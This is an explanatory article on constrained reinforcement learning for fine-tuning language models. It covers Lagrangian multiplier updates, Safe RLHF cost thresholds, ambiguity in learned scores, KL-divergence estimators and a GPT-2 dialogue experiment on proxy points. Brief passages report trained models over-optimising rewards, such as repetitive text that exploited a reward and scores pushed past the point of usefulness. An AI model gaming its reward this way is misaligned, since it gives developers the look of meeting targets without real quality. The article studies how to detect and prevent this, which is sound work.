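# Checking whether constrained reinforcement learning policies satisfy their training-time reward thresholds

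## Constrained reinforcement learning and its thresholds

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to do as well as possible on one measure while keeping other measures within limits its developers chose in advance. For example, a developer might want a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers within a set limit. Training pushes the system towards meeting these limits, but only testing the trained system can show whether it does.

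In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return of a policy is the total reward it collects over an episode, averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. (Many authors also discount later rewards.) The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

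Fine-tuning a language model fits this scheme. The state is a prompt $x$, the action is a response $y$, and the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over responses. An episode lasts one step, so the expected return is the expected score of a response, averaged over prompts and over the model's sampling. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action and the text so far as the state. The choice matters little for thresholds, because the scores usually apply to finished responses.

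A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions instead of one. As Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, puts it, one of them sets the objective and the others restrict what policies can do. The idea is older than language models. Eitan Altman's textbook on these processes, in Routledge's description, deals with a single controller that has several objectives, such as minimising delays and maximising throughput. Writing $J_0(\pi)$ for the expected score to maximise, $J_1(\pi), \dots, J_n(\pi)$ for the other expected scores and $b_i$ for the threshold on score $i$, the problem is

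$$\max_{\pi} \; J_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \ge b_i \;\; \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

This form includes only lower bounds, but a threshold can also be an upper bound or a target. In all three cases, the constraint margin $m_i(\pi)$ is the distance between the policy's expected score and its threshold, signed so that it is positive when the constraint is met.

| Threshold | Condition | Constraint margin $m_i(\pi)$ |
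|---|---|---|
| Floor | $J_i(\pi) \ge b_i$ | $J_i(\pi) - b_i$ |
| Ceiling | $J_i(\pi) \le b_i$ | $b_i - J_i(\pi)$ |
| Target | $J_i(\pi) = b_i$ | $-\lvert J_i(\pi) - b_i \rvert$ |

A policy is feasible if none of its margins is negative. The best possible margin for a target is zero, and no real policy reaches it exactly, so in practice a target needs a tolerance.

Recent language-model work includes floors, ceilings and targets. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets a floor. A second language model grades from 0 to 1 how well each response obeys the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and the expected grade must be at least $\tau$. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a ceiling on average response length, 2,000 tokens in one of its runs. One method from Moskovitz and colleagues holds two measures of dialogue quality at target values, because pushing either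 measure higher made the dialogue worse by other metrics. Margins are in the units of their scores, so a margin of 50 tokens can't be compared with a margin of 0.05 on a compliance grade without rescaling. *LACONIC* divides by the token budget. *CAPO* (2026), a method that rewrites prompts without changing the model's weights, normalises the margins and plots the worst of them for each candidate.

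### The Safe RLHF objective

The standard language-model instance comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare pairs of responses, and a model fitted to their choices supplies the reward. Dai and colleagues fit two such models. A reward model $R(y, x)$ scores helpfulness, and a cost model $C(y, x)$ scores harm, with zero as its dividing line between harmless and harmful. Their first statement of the goal was strict: maximise expected reward subject to $C(y, x) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response. They judged that guarantee hard to reach with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a constraint on the average:

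$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y, x)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(y, x)\right] \le b.$$

This constraint is a ceiling on expected cost, with margin $b - \mathbb{E}[C]$. Dai and colleagues, who write the limit $b$ as $-d$, set it to 0 in the first round of training and $-3$ in the second and third. Under a single cost model, a policy with an average cost of $-1$ would have a margin of $+1$ against the first limit and $-2$ against the later one. But they fitted new cost models as training went on, so costs and limits are not exactly comparable across rounds.

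Training also penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) includes that penalty in the objective and still presents this as the formulation to build on. It also lists successors that replace the average with a stricter condition, such as a guarantee that the constraint holds with high confidence.

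### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the constraints have to go into that number somehow. The usual device is the Lagrangian, which adds each margin to the objective with a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_0(\pi) + \sum_{i} \lambda_i \, m_i(\pi).$$

For a fixed policy with a negative margin, raising that margin's multiplier lowers $L$ without limit. If every margin is zero or positive, the minimum of $L$ over the multipliers is $J_0(\pi)$, reached when they are all zero. So a policy that maximises this minimum also maximises $J_0$ among the feasible policies, and the constrained problem becomes $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda)$.

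Algorithms rely on swapping the max and the min. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) shows that the swap is valid for a problem like Safe RLHF's if at least one policy satisfies the constraint with some margin. This condition is easy to meet for a safety constraint, since a model that refuses anything doubtful will usually satisfy it.

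Primal-dual training then alternates two steps. The policy step nudges the policy to increase $L$, which for Safe RLHF means training on the combined score $R - \lambda C$. The multiplier step nudges each $\lambda_i$ to decrease $L$. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda_i$ is simply the margin, so with a step size $\eta$ and an estimate $\hat m_i$ of the margin, the update is

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0, \; \lambda_i - \eta \, \hat m_i\right).$$

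The multiplier rises when the margin is negative and falls when the margin is positive. A target is a floor and a ceiling set at the same value, so its two multipliers act in opposite directions and combine into a single multiplier that may be positive or negative.

The example below uses invented batch costs and one ceiling on expected cost, $b = 0$, with $\lambda$ starting at 1 and $\eta = 0.5$. The last column gives $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the share of the next policy update that goes to reducing cost when the reward and cost weights are scaled to sum to one, as in Dai and colleagues' method.

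| Update | Average cost in the batch | Margin | New multiplier | Share given to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 71% |
| 3 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 2.4 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.9 | 66% |

At the second update, the cost has dropped by more than half, but the multiplier keeps rising because the constraint is still violated. At the third update, the policy satisfies the constraint and the multiplier falls, but only to 1.9, nearly double its starting value. If the cost stayed at −1.0, the multiplier would reach zero after four more updates, and training would then optimize only helpfulness until the policy violated the constraint again.

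Dai and colleagues use a variant that updates the logarithm of the multiplier: $\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda \, (\mathbb{E}[C] - b)$. In their first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.01, so one update with an average cost of 2.0 would have raised the multiplier only to about 1.02. The multiplier here can shrink towards zero but never reaches it.

### Why training against a threshold does not establish compliance

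Running this procedure doesn't guarantee that the policy meets its thresholds, partly because the margin in the update is an estimate. Chen and colleagues compute theirs from the average grade of one small group of sampled responses, so if the prompt is easy, the group can clear the floor however the policy performs on other prompts. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) sets an accuracy floor relative to a reference model and estimates both models' accuracy on the same small batch, so both the score and the threshold are noisy. Dai and colleagues use a moving average of the cost, which is steadier but includes responses from earlier versions of the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the noise destabilised the multipliers, so they squashed the multipliers into a fixed range. They also found that learned predictions of each score were inaccurate early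 in training and could put a constraint on the wrong side of its threshold, so they used the scores from the sampled episodes instead.

The penalty can also come too late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard update is a form of integral control, so the multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations. If it starts at zero, the policy must exceed the limit before any penalty applies. The convergence proofs they cite assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy can violate the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect. In their simulated robot tasks, the cost often overshot its limit or oscillated around it. They add one term for the current size of the violation and another for how fast the cost is growing. The second term can raise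 the penalty before the policy crosses the limit.

Even the correct Lagrange multiplier does not guarantee that a policy meets its cost limit. Suppose a model can answer only boldly or cautiously. Bold answers score 10 for helpfulness and +2 for cost, cautious answers score 4 and −1, and the limit on expected cost is 0. The best feasible policy answers boldly a third of the time, which gives an expected helpfulness of 6 and an expected cost of 0. The correct multiplier is 2, so the Lagrangian score is 10 − 2 × 2 = 6 for a bold answer and 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 for a cautious one. Every mixture of the two therefore has the same score, including the policy that always answers boldly and exceeds the limit by 2. With a slightly smaller multiplier, the always-bold policy scores highest, and with a slightly larger one, the always-cautious policy does.

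So a policy can maximise the Lagrangian at the right multiplier and still violate the constraint. Wachi and colleagues call the belief that one can fix the weight and solve an ordinary unconstrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) construct a task where maximising a weighted sum of the rewards does not yield the optimal policy, whatever the weights. A KL penalty reduces this problem for language models because it breaks ties like the one above, and Wachi and colleagues derive a formula for the optimal policy given the right multiplier. But nobody knows the right multiplier beforehand, and a trained network only approximates the formula.

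### Four questions about compliance

"Does it meet the threshold?" can mean several things. Write $\pi_k$ for the iterate, the policy as it stands after update $k$, and $K$ for the last update. For a ceiling $b$ on cost, someone checking a run might want to know any of the following:

- Does the current iterate comply, that is, is $m(\pi_k) \ge 0$ right now?
- Does the final policy comply, that is, is $m(\pi_K) \ge 0$?
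- Does the average over the run comply, that is, is $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m(\pi_k) \ge 0$?
- Does each response comply, that is, is $C(y, x) \le b$ for every prompt and every response, and not just in expectation?

Stooke and colleagues distinguish between constraining only the solution, as in the textbook problem, and constraining every iterate. A robot that learns by moving about can damage itself at any point in training, so they would like every iterate to stay within the limit. They score their runs by adding up the violations, without letting compliant updates offset them. When a language model is fine-tuned, its bad answers normally go to a scoring function rather than a user, so the final policy matters most. Earlier iterates still matter if a developer might release one of them.

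Compliance on average over the run is the weakest of these properties and the closest to what the basic theory offers. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that, even under favourable assumptions, their procedure guarantees convergence only for the averages of the policies and multipliers, not for the final policy. In the example above, a run that spent a third of its updates at the always-bold policy and the rest at the always-cautious one would average exactly the permitted cost, yet a third of its iterates, possibly including the last, would violate the constraint. Conversely, if every iterate complies, so do the average and the final policy.

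If every response meets a limit, the average does too, but the average can meet it even when some responses don't. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero, which meets a limit of zero. Sometimes a developer wants only the average to comply. Liu and colleagues set an average token budget rather than a cap on each response because hard problems need more tokens than easy ones. Their model, trained to a 2,000-token budget, used an average of 3,976 tokens on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 1,556 on the easier MATH benchmark. For harm, a limit on every response is closer to what people care about, and Dai and colleagues started from one. But almost no language model could strictly satisfy it, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability, and some of those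 strings are harmful. A check can measure how often responses exceed the limit, and on which prompts.

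## The scores on which thresholds are set

What meeting a threshold achieves depends on the score. A floor of 0.8 is easy to interpret if the score is the share of correct answers, but may mean nothing without further information if the score is a learned reward. Developers of language models set thresholds on overlap with a reference answer, classifier outputs, pass/fail tests, learned rewards and costs, and distance from the starting model.

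### Overlap with a reference answer

The simplest automatic scores compare a response with a reference, an answer that a person wrote to the same prompt. Other researchers had been using two such scores as rewards for several years, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, by the time Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model on human judgements in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

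BLEU measures precision. It takes the response's sequences of one, two, three and four words, finds what share of each also occurs in the reference, and averages the four shares geometrically, with a penalty for responses shorter than the reference. ROUGE is a family of scores, and its commonest members measure recall, the share of the reference's word sequences that turn up in the response. METEOR combines the two. It pairs up single words, accepting shared stems and synonyms as well as exact matches. With $m$ matched words, precision $P$ is $m$ divided by the length of the response and recall $R$ is $m$ divided by the length of the reference. In its original form,

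$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3\right),$$

where $c$ is the number of chunks, meaning unbroken runs of matched words in the same order. All three scores run from 0 to 1, though METEOR stops just short of 1 and many papers multiply BLEU and ROUGE by 100.

Suppose the prompt is "What did you do at the weekend?" and the reference is "I went to the beach with my sister". Here are two invented replies:

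| Reply | Matched words | Precision | Recall | Chunks | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I went to the moon with my sister | 7 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 2 | 0.86 |
| We spent Saturday by the sea | 1 | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.06 |

For the first reply, the fraction in the formula is 0.875 and the penalty is 0.5 × (2/7)³, or about 0.01. The second reply is a good answer, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference. A minimum METEOR score is therefore a minimum average resemblance to one person's wording. This matters less in translation, where acceptable answers have many words in common, than in conversation, where they may have almost none. Even a good conversational policy will get a low average, and the formula gives no way to tell which averages are too low. Moskovitz and colleagues, who used METEOR as one of their two dialogue scores, found its threshold by experiment.

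### Classifier scores

Their other score measured intent. A classifier assigns each reply a label such as "informing" or "asking", and the reply scores 1 if its label matches the reference's and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the match rate, so a floor of 0.5 requires a match on at least half of the replies. Almost nothing else about the reply affects the score, so a reply about a trip to the moon can score as well as one about a trip to the beach. The score also includes the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier reports a match for 90% of the replies with the right intent and 10% of those with the wrong one, a policy whose replies have the right intent 87.5% of the time will have an expected score of 0.8.

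Some developers instead use classifiers' graded outputs. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combines the outputs of several style classifiers into one reward. One of the rewards in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments is the log-odds that a text is positive, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a predicted probability $p$, which has no upper or lower limit. Averaging log-odds can give a very different result from averaging probabilities. For example, two texts with log-odds of +6 and −2 have an average of +2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. But the average of their probabilities is only 56%, and just one of the texts is more likely positive than not. A floor on average log-odds therefore lets a few extremely positive texts make up for many negative ones.

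### Pass/fail indicators

An indicator cost is 1 when a response breaks a rule and 0 when it doesn't. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 1 \times \Pr(\text{violation}) + 0 \times \Pr(\text{no violation}) = \Pr(\text{violation}),$$

so a limit of 0.01 means one violation in a hundred. This makes indicators the easiest scores to threshold. There is no unit to interpret, and 0.01 means the same for a formatting rule as for a collision.

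For this reason, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) use only indicator costs in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. In a simulated grid, they set limits of 0.01 on stepping onto lava and on letting a battery fall below 10%. In a driving simulation, they set the same limit on at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. With school maths problems, they train the model to be brief and constrain whether its answer is correct, follows the required format and is a valid integer. The correctness constraint is there to stop the model from shortening its answers at the expense of getting them right. They say they don't think correctness matters only up to a threshold, so a policy that just meets the constraint is not necessarily good enough.

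The violation rate also depends on the unit it is measured over. Girgis and colleagues count violations per trajectory, meaning a complete run of the agent. If the limit of 0.01 applied to each step, a 20-step trajectory could average 0.2 violations, and up to one trajectory in five could include a violation. Indicators also don't record severity, since a scrape and a fatal crash both count as 1.

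Scores between 0 and 1 are not always rates. In the method of Chen and colleagues, an average compliance grade of 0.8 could mean that every response earned 0.8, or that four-fifths complied fully and the rest ignored the system prompt. Replacing each grade with a pass/fail judgement would distinguish the two cases, but would require deciding what counts as a pass.

### Learned reward and cost models

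Developers usually fit reward and cost models to people's comparisons under an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. For a cost model $C$, it gives the probability that a person judges response $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$ as

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(y_1, x) - C(y_2, x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a difference of 4 to 98%. Training fits the function $C$ to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\ln \sigma(C(y_w, x) - C(y_l, x))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person called more harmful and $y_l$ is the other.

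Now add to every cost a number $k(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The difference becomes

$$\big[C(y_w, x) + k(x)\big] - \big[C(y_l, x) + k(x)\big] = C(y_w, x) - C(y_l, x).$$

Adding $k(x)$ to the cost leaves the loss unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine which $k(x)$ is right. But it raises the expected cost by the average of $k(x)$ over prompts, so "expected cost at most zero" has no fixed meaning here. Suppose a cost model gives refusals −1 and harmful answers +3. A second model that gives them 9 and 13 fits the comparisons equally well, and so does a third that gives them −11 and −7. With a ceiling of zero, a policy that always refuses complies under the first model, no policy complies under the second, and every policy complies under the third.

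This ambiguity does not matter in ordinary RLHF, because the extra term adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. It becomes a problem only when someone compares the expected score with a fixed number, as a constraint requires. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) nevertheless sets minimum scores on objectives modeled this way. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, set a maximum of zero on a cost they define only through comparisons. They assume that the true cost lies between two fixed bounds, which limits how far it could shift but does not determine where zero lies.

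One partial remedy is to measure scores relative to the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues shift and rescale their reward model so that the starting model's responses have an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. A floor of 0.5 then means that the policy's average score must be at least half a standard deviation above the starting model's. Because the shift uses an average over prompts, the floor keeps this meaning only for a similar mix of prompts. It also can't express an absolute requirement. If the starting model is often harmful, a policy that improves on it by half a standard deviation may still often be harmful.

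### How Safe RLHF fixes the zero

Dai and colleagues collect an extra piece of information. Besides ranking responses, their crowdworkers label each one safe or unsafe, and a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Writing $s = +1$ for an unsafe response and $s = -1$ for a safe one, the loss for the cost model is the average over the data of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(C(y_w, x) - C(y_l, x)\big) \; - \; \ln \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w, x)\big) \; - \; \ln \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l, x)\big).$$

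The first term is the familiar comparison. The other two depend on each cost separately, and they are small only when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. For a pair with one unsafe and one safe response, adding 3 to both costs has this effect:

| Cost of unsafe response | Cost of safe response | Comparison term | Label terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
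| +5 | +1 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 1.34 |

The comparison term is the same for both rows, but the label terms penalise the second heavily because a safe response now has a positive cost.

Dai and colleagues justify the label terms by imagining, for each prompt, a response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labelling a response unsafe is then the same as judging it more harmful than this imaginary one, so $\sigma(C)$ is the model's estimate of the probability that a crowdworker would label the response unsafe. A cost of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

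When Dai and colleagues left out the comparisons and used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less, even though that output also has a natural zero. Their explanation is that the comparisons give training a direction, in addition to the threshold it gets from the labels.

Even with the zero in place, the boundary between safe and unsafe responses is uncertain. It depends on the crowdworkers' labels, and they agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time. The cost model must also reproduce that boundary on new responses. It classified safety correctly 95.6% of the time in the first round of training and about 85% of the time in the next two, so some unsafe responses count towards compliance.

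An expected cost is also an average of log-odds, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same loss and a limit of zero. The model they judged best met the limit, with an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, 49% of the responses had a positive cost. Dai and colleagues introduced their adjustable limit to control how often the model produces harmful responses, but the limit does not correspond to a particular rate. Finding the rate requires counting the responses with positive costs, which reduces each cost to an indicator of whether it is above zero.

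### KL divergence from the starting model

The last kind of score doesn't measure the quality of responses at all. The KL divergence between a policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\ell], \qquad \ell = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over prompts. It is 0 if the two models are identical and has no upper limit. Its unit is the nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the KL is 6 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so a ceiling per response is stricter for long responses than for short ones, and a ceiling per token is a different constraint.

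An exact calculation would have to include every possible response, so developers sample responses from the policy and average an estimate over them. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three estimates, which most later work calls $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. The first, $\ell$, has the right average, but single values are often negative, although the KL never is. The second, $\ell^2/2$, is never negative but has the wrong average. The third, $\ell + e^{-\ell} - 1$, is never negative and has the right average, because the average of $e^{-\ell}$ under the policy is 1.

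Schulman tested $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. With a true KL of 0.5, the average of $k_2$ differed from the true KL by 25%, and $k_3$ had the smallest standard deviation. Schulman concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be a strictly better estimator.

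That conclusion does not hold for every pair of language models. For example, a starting model might answer with a single token, A or B, with equal probability, while the policy chooses A 99% of the time. The true KL is then 0.64.

| Estimate | Value when the sample is A | Value when the sample is B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.68 | −3.91 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| $k_2$ | 0.23 | 7.65 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
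| $k_3$ | 0.19 | 45.09 | 0.64 | 4.47 |

Here $k_3$ is about ten times as noisy as $k_1$, because its estimate depends mostly on the rare token B. A batch of 50 samples has a 61% chance of containing no B. When that happens, $k_3$ gives 0.19 and $k_1$ gives 0.68. With a ceiling of 0.5, a check that uses $k_3$ would therefore pass a policy that violates the constraint.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same problem in a real model. They fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, to write positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per estimate, $k_1$ gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the fine-tuned model hardly ever wrote. In theory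 $k_3$ has the right average, and Amini and colleagues attribute the gap to numerical instability. A developer with a ceiling of 6.5 would have failed the policy using $k_1$ and passed it using $k_3$.

Their own estimate uses both models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the sampled one. It calculates the KL exactly at each position in a sampled response and adds up the results, so it varies only because the preceding text is sampled. It gives 0.64 every time in the one-token example, and it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 in the film-review experiment. Of the estimates here, it is the best supported for checking a KL threshold.

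Other shortcuts can shift the average. According to the PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy being scored, so tokens sampled from an earlier version give a biased estimate. Some developers also clip extreme log-ratios. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that tighter clipping reduces sampling noise but moves training further from the true KL objective.

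### Measuring the KL and training against it

An estimate that works well for checking the KL may not work for reducing it in training. Training needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating an unbiased estimate of the KL does not generally give an unbiased gradient, because changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. Differentiating $k_1$ gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating $k_3$ gives the gradient of a different quantity, the KL with the two models swapped. Differentiating $k_2$ gives an unbiased gradient, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes reporting the value of $k_3$ while training with the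 gradient of $k_2$.

Alternatively, a developer can subtract the estimate from the reward that the reinforcement learning algorithm maximises. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared both placements by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Only $k_1$ in the reward gives an unbiased gradient, and those runs were stable. Runs that differentiated $k_1$ were unstable, and runs with $k_3$ in the reward collapsed. Runs that differentiated $k_3$, a popular choice, were stable despite the biased gradient. Stability also depends on the kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) covers models that do not write strictly from left to right, and found that differentiating $k_3$ over whole responses caused sudden spikes in the gradient and only $k_2$ trained well. A KL penalty in the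 training code is therefore weak evidence that the KL stayed low, so a developer has to measure the KL itself.

### The KL coefficient as a multiplier

Most fine-tuning subtracts $\beta \, \mathrm{KL}$ from the reward with a fixed coefficient $\beta$, which sets a price on KL rather than a threshold. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore chose a KL target and adjusted $\beta$ after each update:

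$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

The clip function keeps $e_t$ between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 8 nats and a measured KL of 12, the relative excess is 0.5. The clip cuts this to 0.2, so $\beta$ grows by 2%. With a measured KL of 7.2, $\beta$ shrinks by 1%.

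The coefficient $\beta$ is effectively a Lagrange multiplier, and multiplying it by a factor resembles Dai and colleagues' update of the logarithm of $\lambda$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) makes the connection explicit by setting a limit $\Delta$ on the KL and including a term $\lambda(\mathrm{KL} - \Delta)$ in the Lagrangian. Formally, the threshold is an upper limit, since $\beta$ never becomes negative and so never pushes the policy away from the starting model. In practice, it often works as a target, because when the KL is below it, the penalty weakens and optimizing for reward moves the policy further from the starting model again.

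$\beta$ adjusts slowly. At 2% per update, it needs 35 updates to double, and the policy may have drifted a long way by then. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run with an adaptive coefficient in which the reward began to fall midway because the KL had grown so large that the penalty outweighed the reward. An adaptive coefficient also doesn't guarantee a particular final KL. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting* used one and still discarded every run that finished with a KL above 20 nats, because larger values tended to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward.

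KL can also be the objective instead of the constraint. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method of Moskovitz and colleagues as keeping the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring the other scores to reach their targets.

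## A dialogue experiment that checked its thresholds during training

Moskovitz and colleagues tried that method and two variants on a small dialogue model, and plotted the model's scores against the thresholds throughout training. Their paper, first posted in October 2023, is one of the earliest to publish this kind of check for a fine-tuned language model. According to the survey *Controllable Text Summarization* (2023), Chan and colleagues had already applied constraints to text generation in 2021, using a constrained Markov decision process to control the length of summaries and other properties, such as how far a summary departs from its source's wording.

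The thresholds in this experiment mark the point where a reward stops being a useful guide to quality, whereas most thresholds express a requirement, such as a limit on harm. When training uses several rewards, each may reach that point at a different time, so stopping the run when quality starts to fall will be too late for some rewards and too early for others. Giving each reward its own threshold avoids this.

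The experiment took its setting from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a software library and benchmark tasks for training language models by reinforcement learning. It used GPT-2 and DailyDialog, a collection of transcripts of conversations between people. Given a snippet of five utterances, the model writes the next one. The two rewards were METEOR and the intent score, with the next utterance in the transcript as the reference. The dataset had about 35,000 utterances for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing.

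Every method used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. A run lasted 128,000 steps, divided into 100 rounds of 1,280. Moskovitz and colleagues repeated most runs with five random seeds.

### Finding the thresholds

To find out where a reward stops being useful, a developer needs a second measure of quality. Human ratings were too expensive, so Moskovitz and colleagues combined six automatic metrics. Three are lexical, meaning that they count words shared with the reference reply: BLEU, a standardised version of it called SacreBLEU, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words. The other three measure diversity: how many three-word sequences occur only once in the generated text, how many different three-word sequences it contains, and how long the longest reply is. After scaling each metric to run from 0 to 1, they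 averaged each group of three and then averaged the two results:

$$\text{evaluation score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_{\text{SacreBLEU}} + x_{\text{ROUGE-2}} + x_{\text{BLEU}}}{3} + \frac{x_{\text{once}} + x_{\text{different}} + x_{\text{longest}}}{3}\right).$$

They then trained the model on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and plotted the evaluation score against the reward. For both METEOR and intent, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They call the reward value where the evaluation score peaked that reward's proxy point. The evaluation score also rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grew.

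The evaluation score is a weak proxy for human judgement. Moskovitz and colleagues wanted a measure that would get worse when training pushed either reward too far, and they say they weren't trying to model human preferences. The score's rise and fall is therefore partly a result of how they chose the metrics. The lexical half of the score also uses the same reference replies as METEOR. One of their sample prompts ends with a doctor telling a patient that an examination is necessary. The patient should speak next, but one constrained model's reply begins "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?" That reply has a listed evaluation score of 0.70, the highest of the six models' replies to the prompt.

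The two rewards are also correlated, so the best value for one may depend on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pooled the data from the ten single-reward runs and fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface that predicts the evaluation score from METEOR and intent together. They masked the regions with too little data and took the highest remaining point. This joint proxy point differed from the two found separately, and it was predicted by the fitted surface, not reached by any of the runs.

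The exact position of the peak is uncertain. A full polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients, and ten runs with 20 evaluations each provide only 200 data points, all along the paths the runs took. The highest point stayed in the same part of the plot when Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the evaluations to 10 and then 5 per run, which supports the peak's general location but not its coordinates to two decimal places.

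The constrained runs used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The METEOR threshold only has to mark where the evaluation score peaks, so it doesn't matter that an average METEOR score is hard to interpret.

The same approach works for learned rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* applies it to a single learned reward model and finds the proxy point by plotting that model's scores against those of a "gold" model, a separate reward model that stands in for human judgement. With only one reward, it doesn't need to fit a joint surface. Learned rewards have an arbitrary zero, but this doesn't matter as long as the threshold and the later scores come from the same reward model and a similar mix of prompts.

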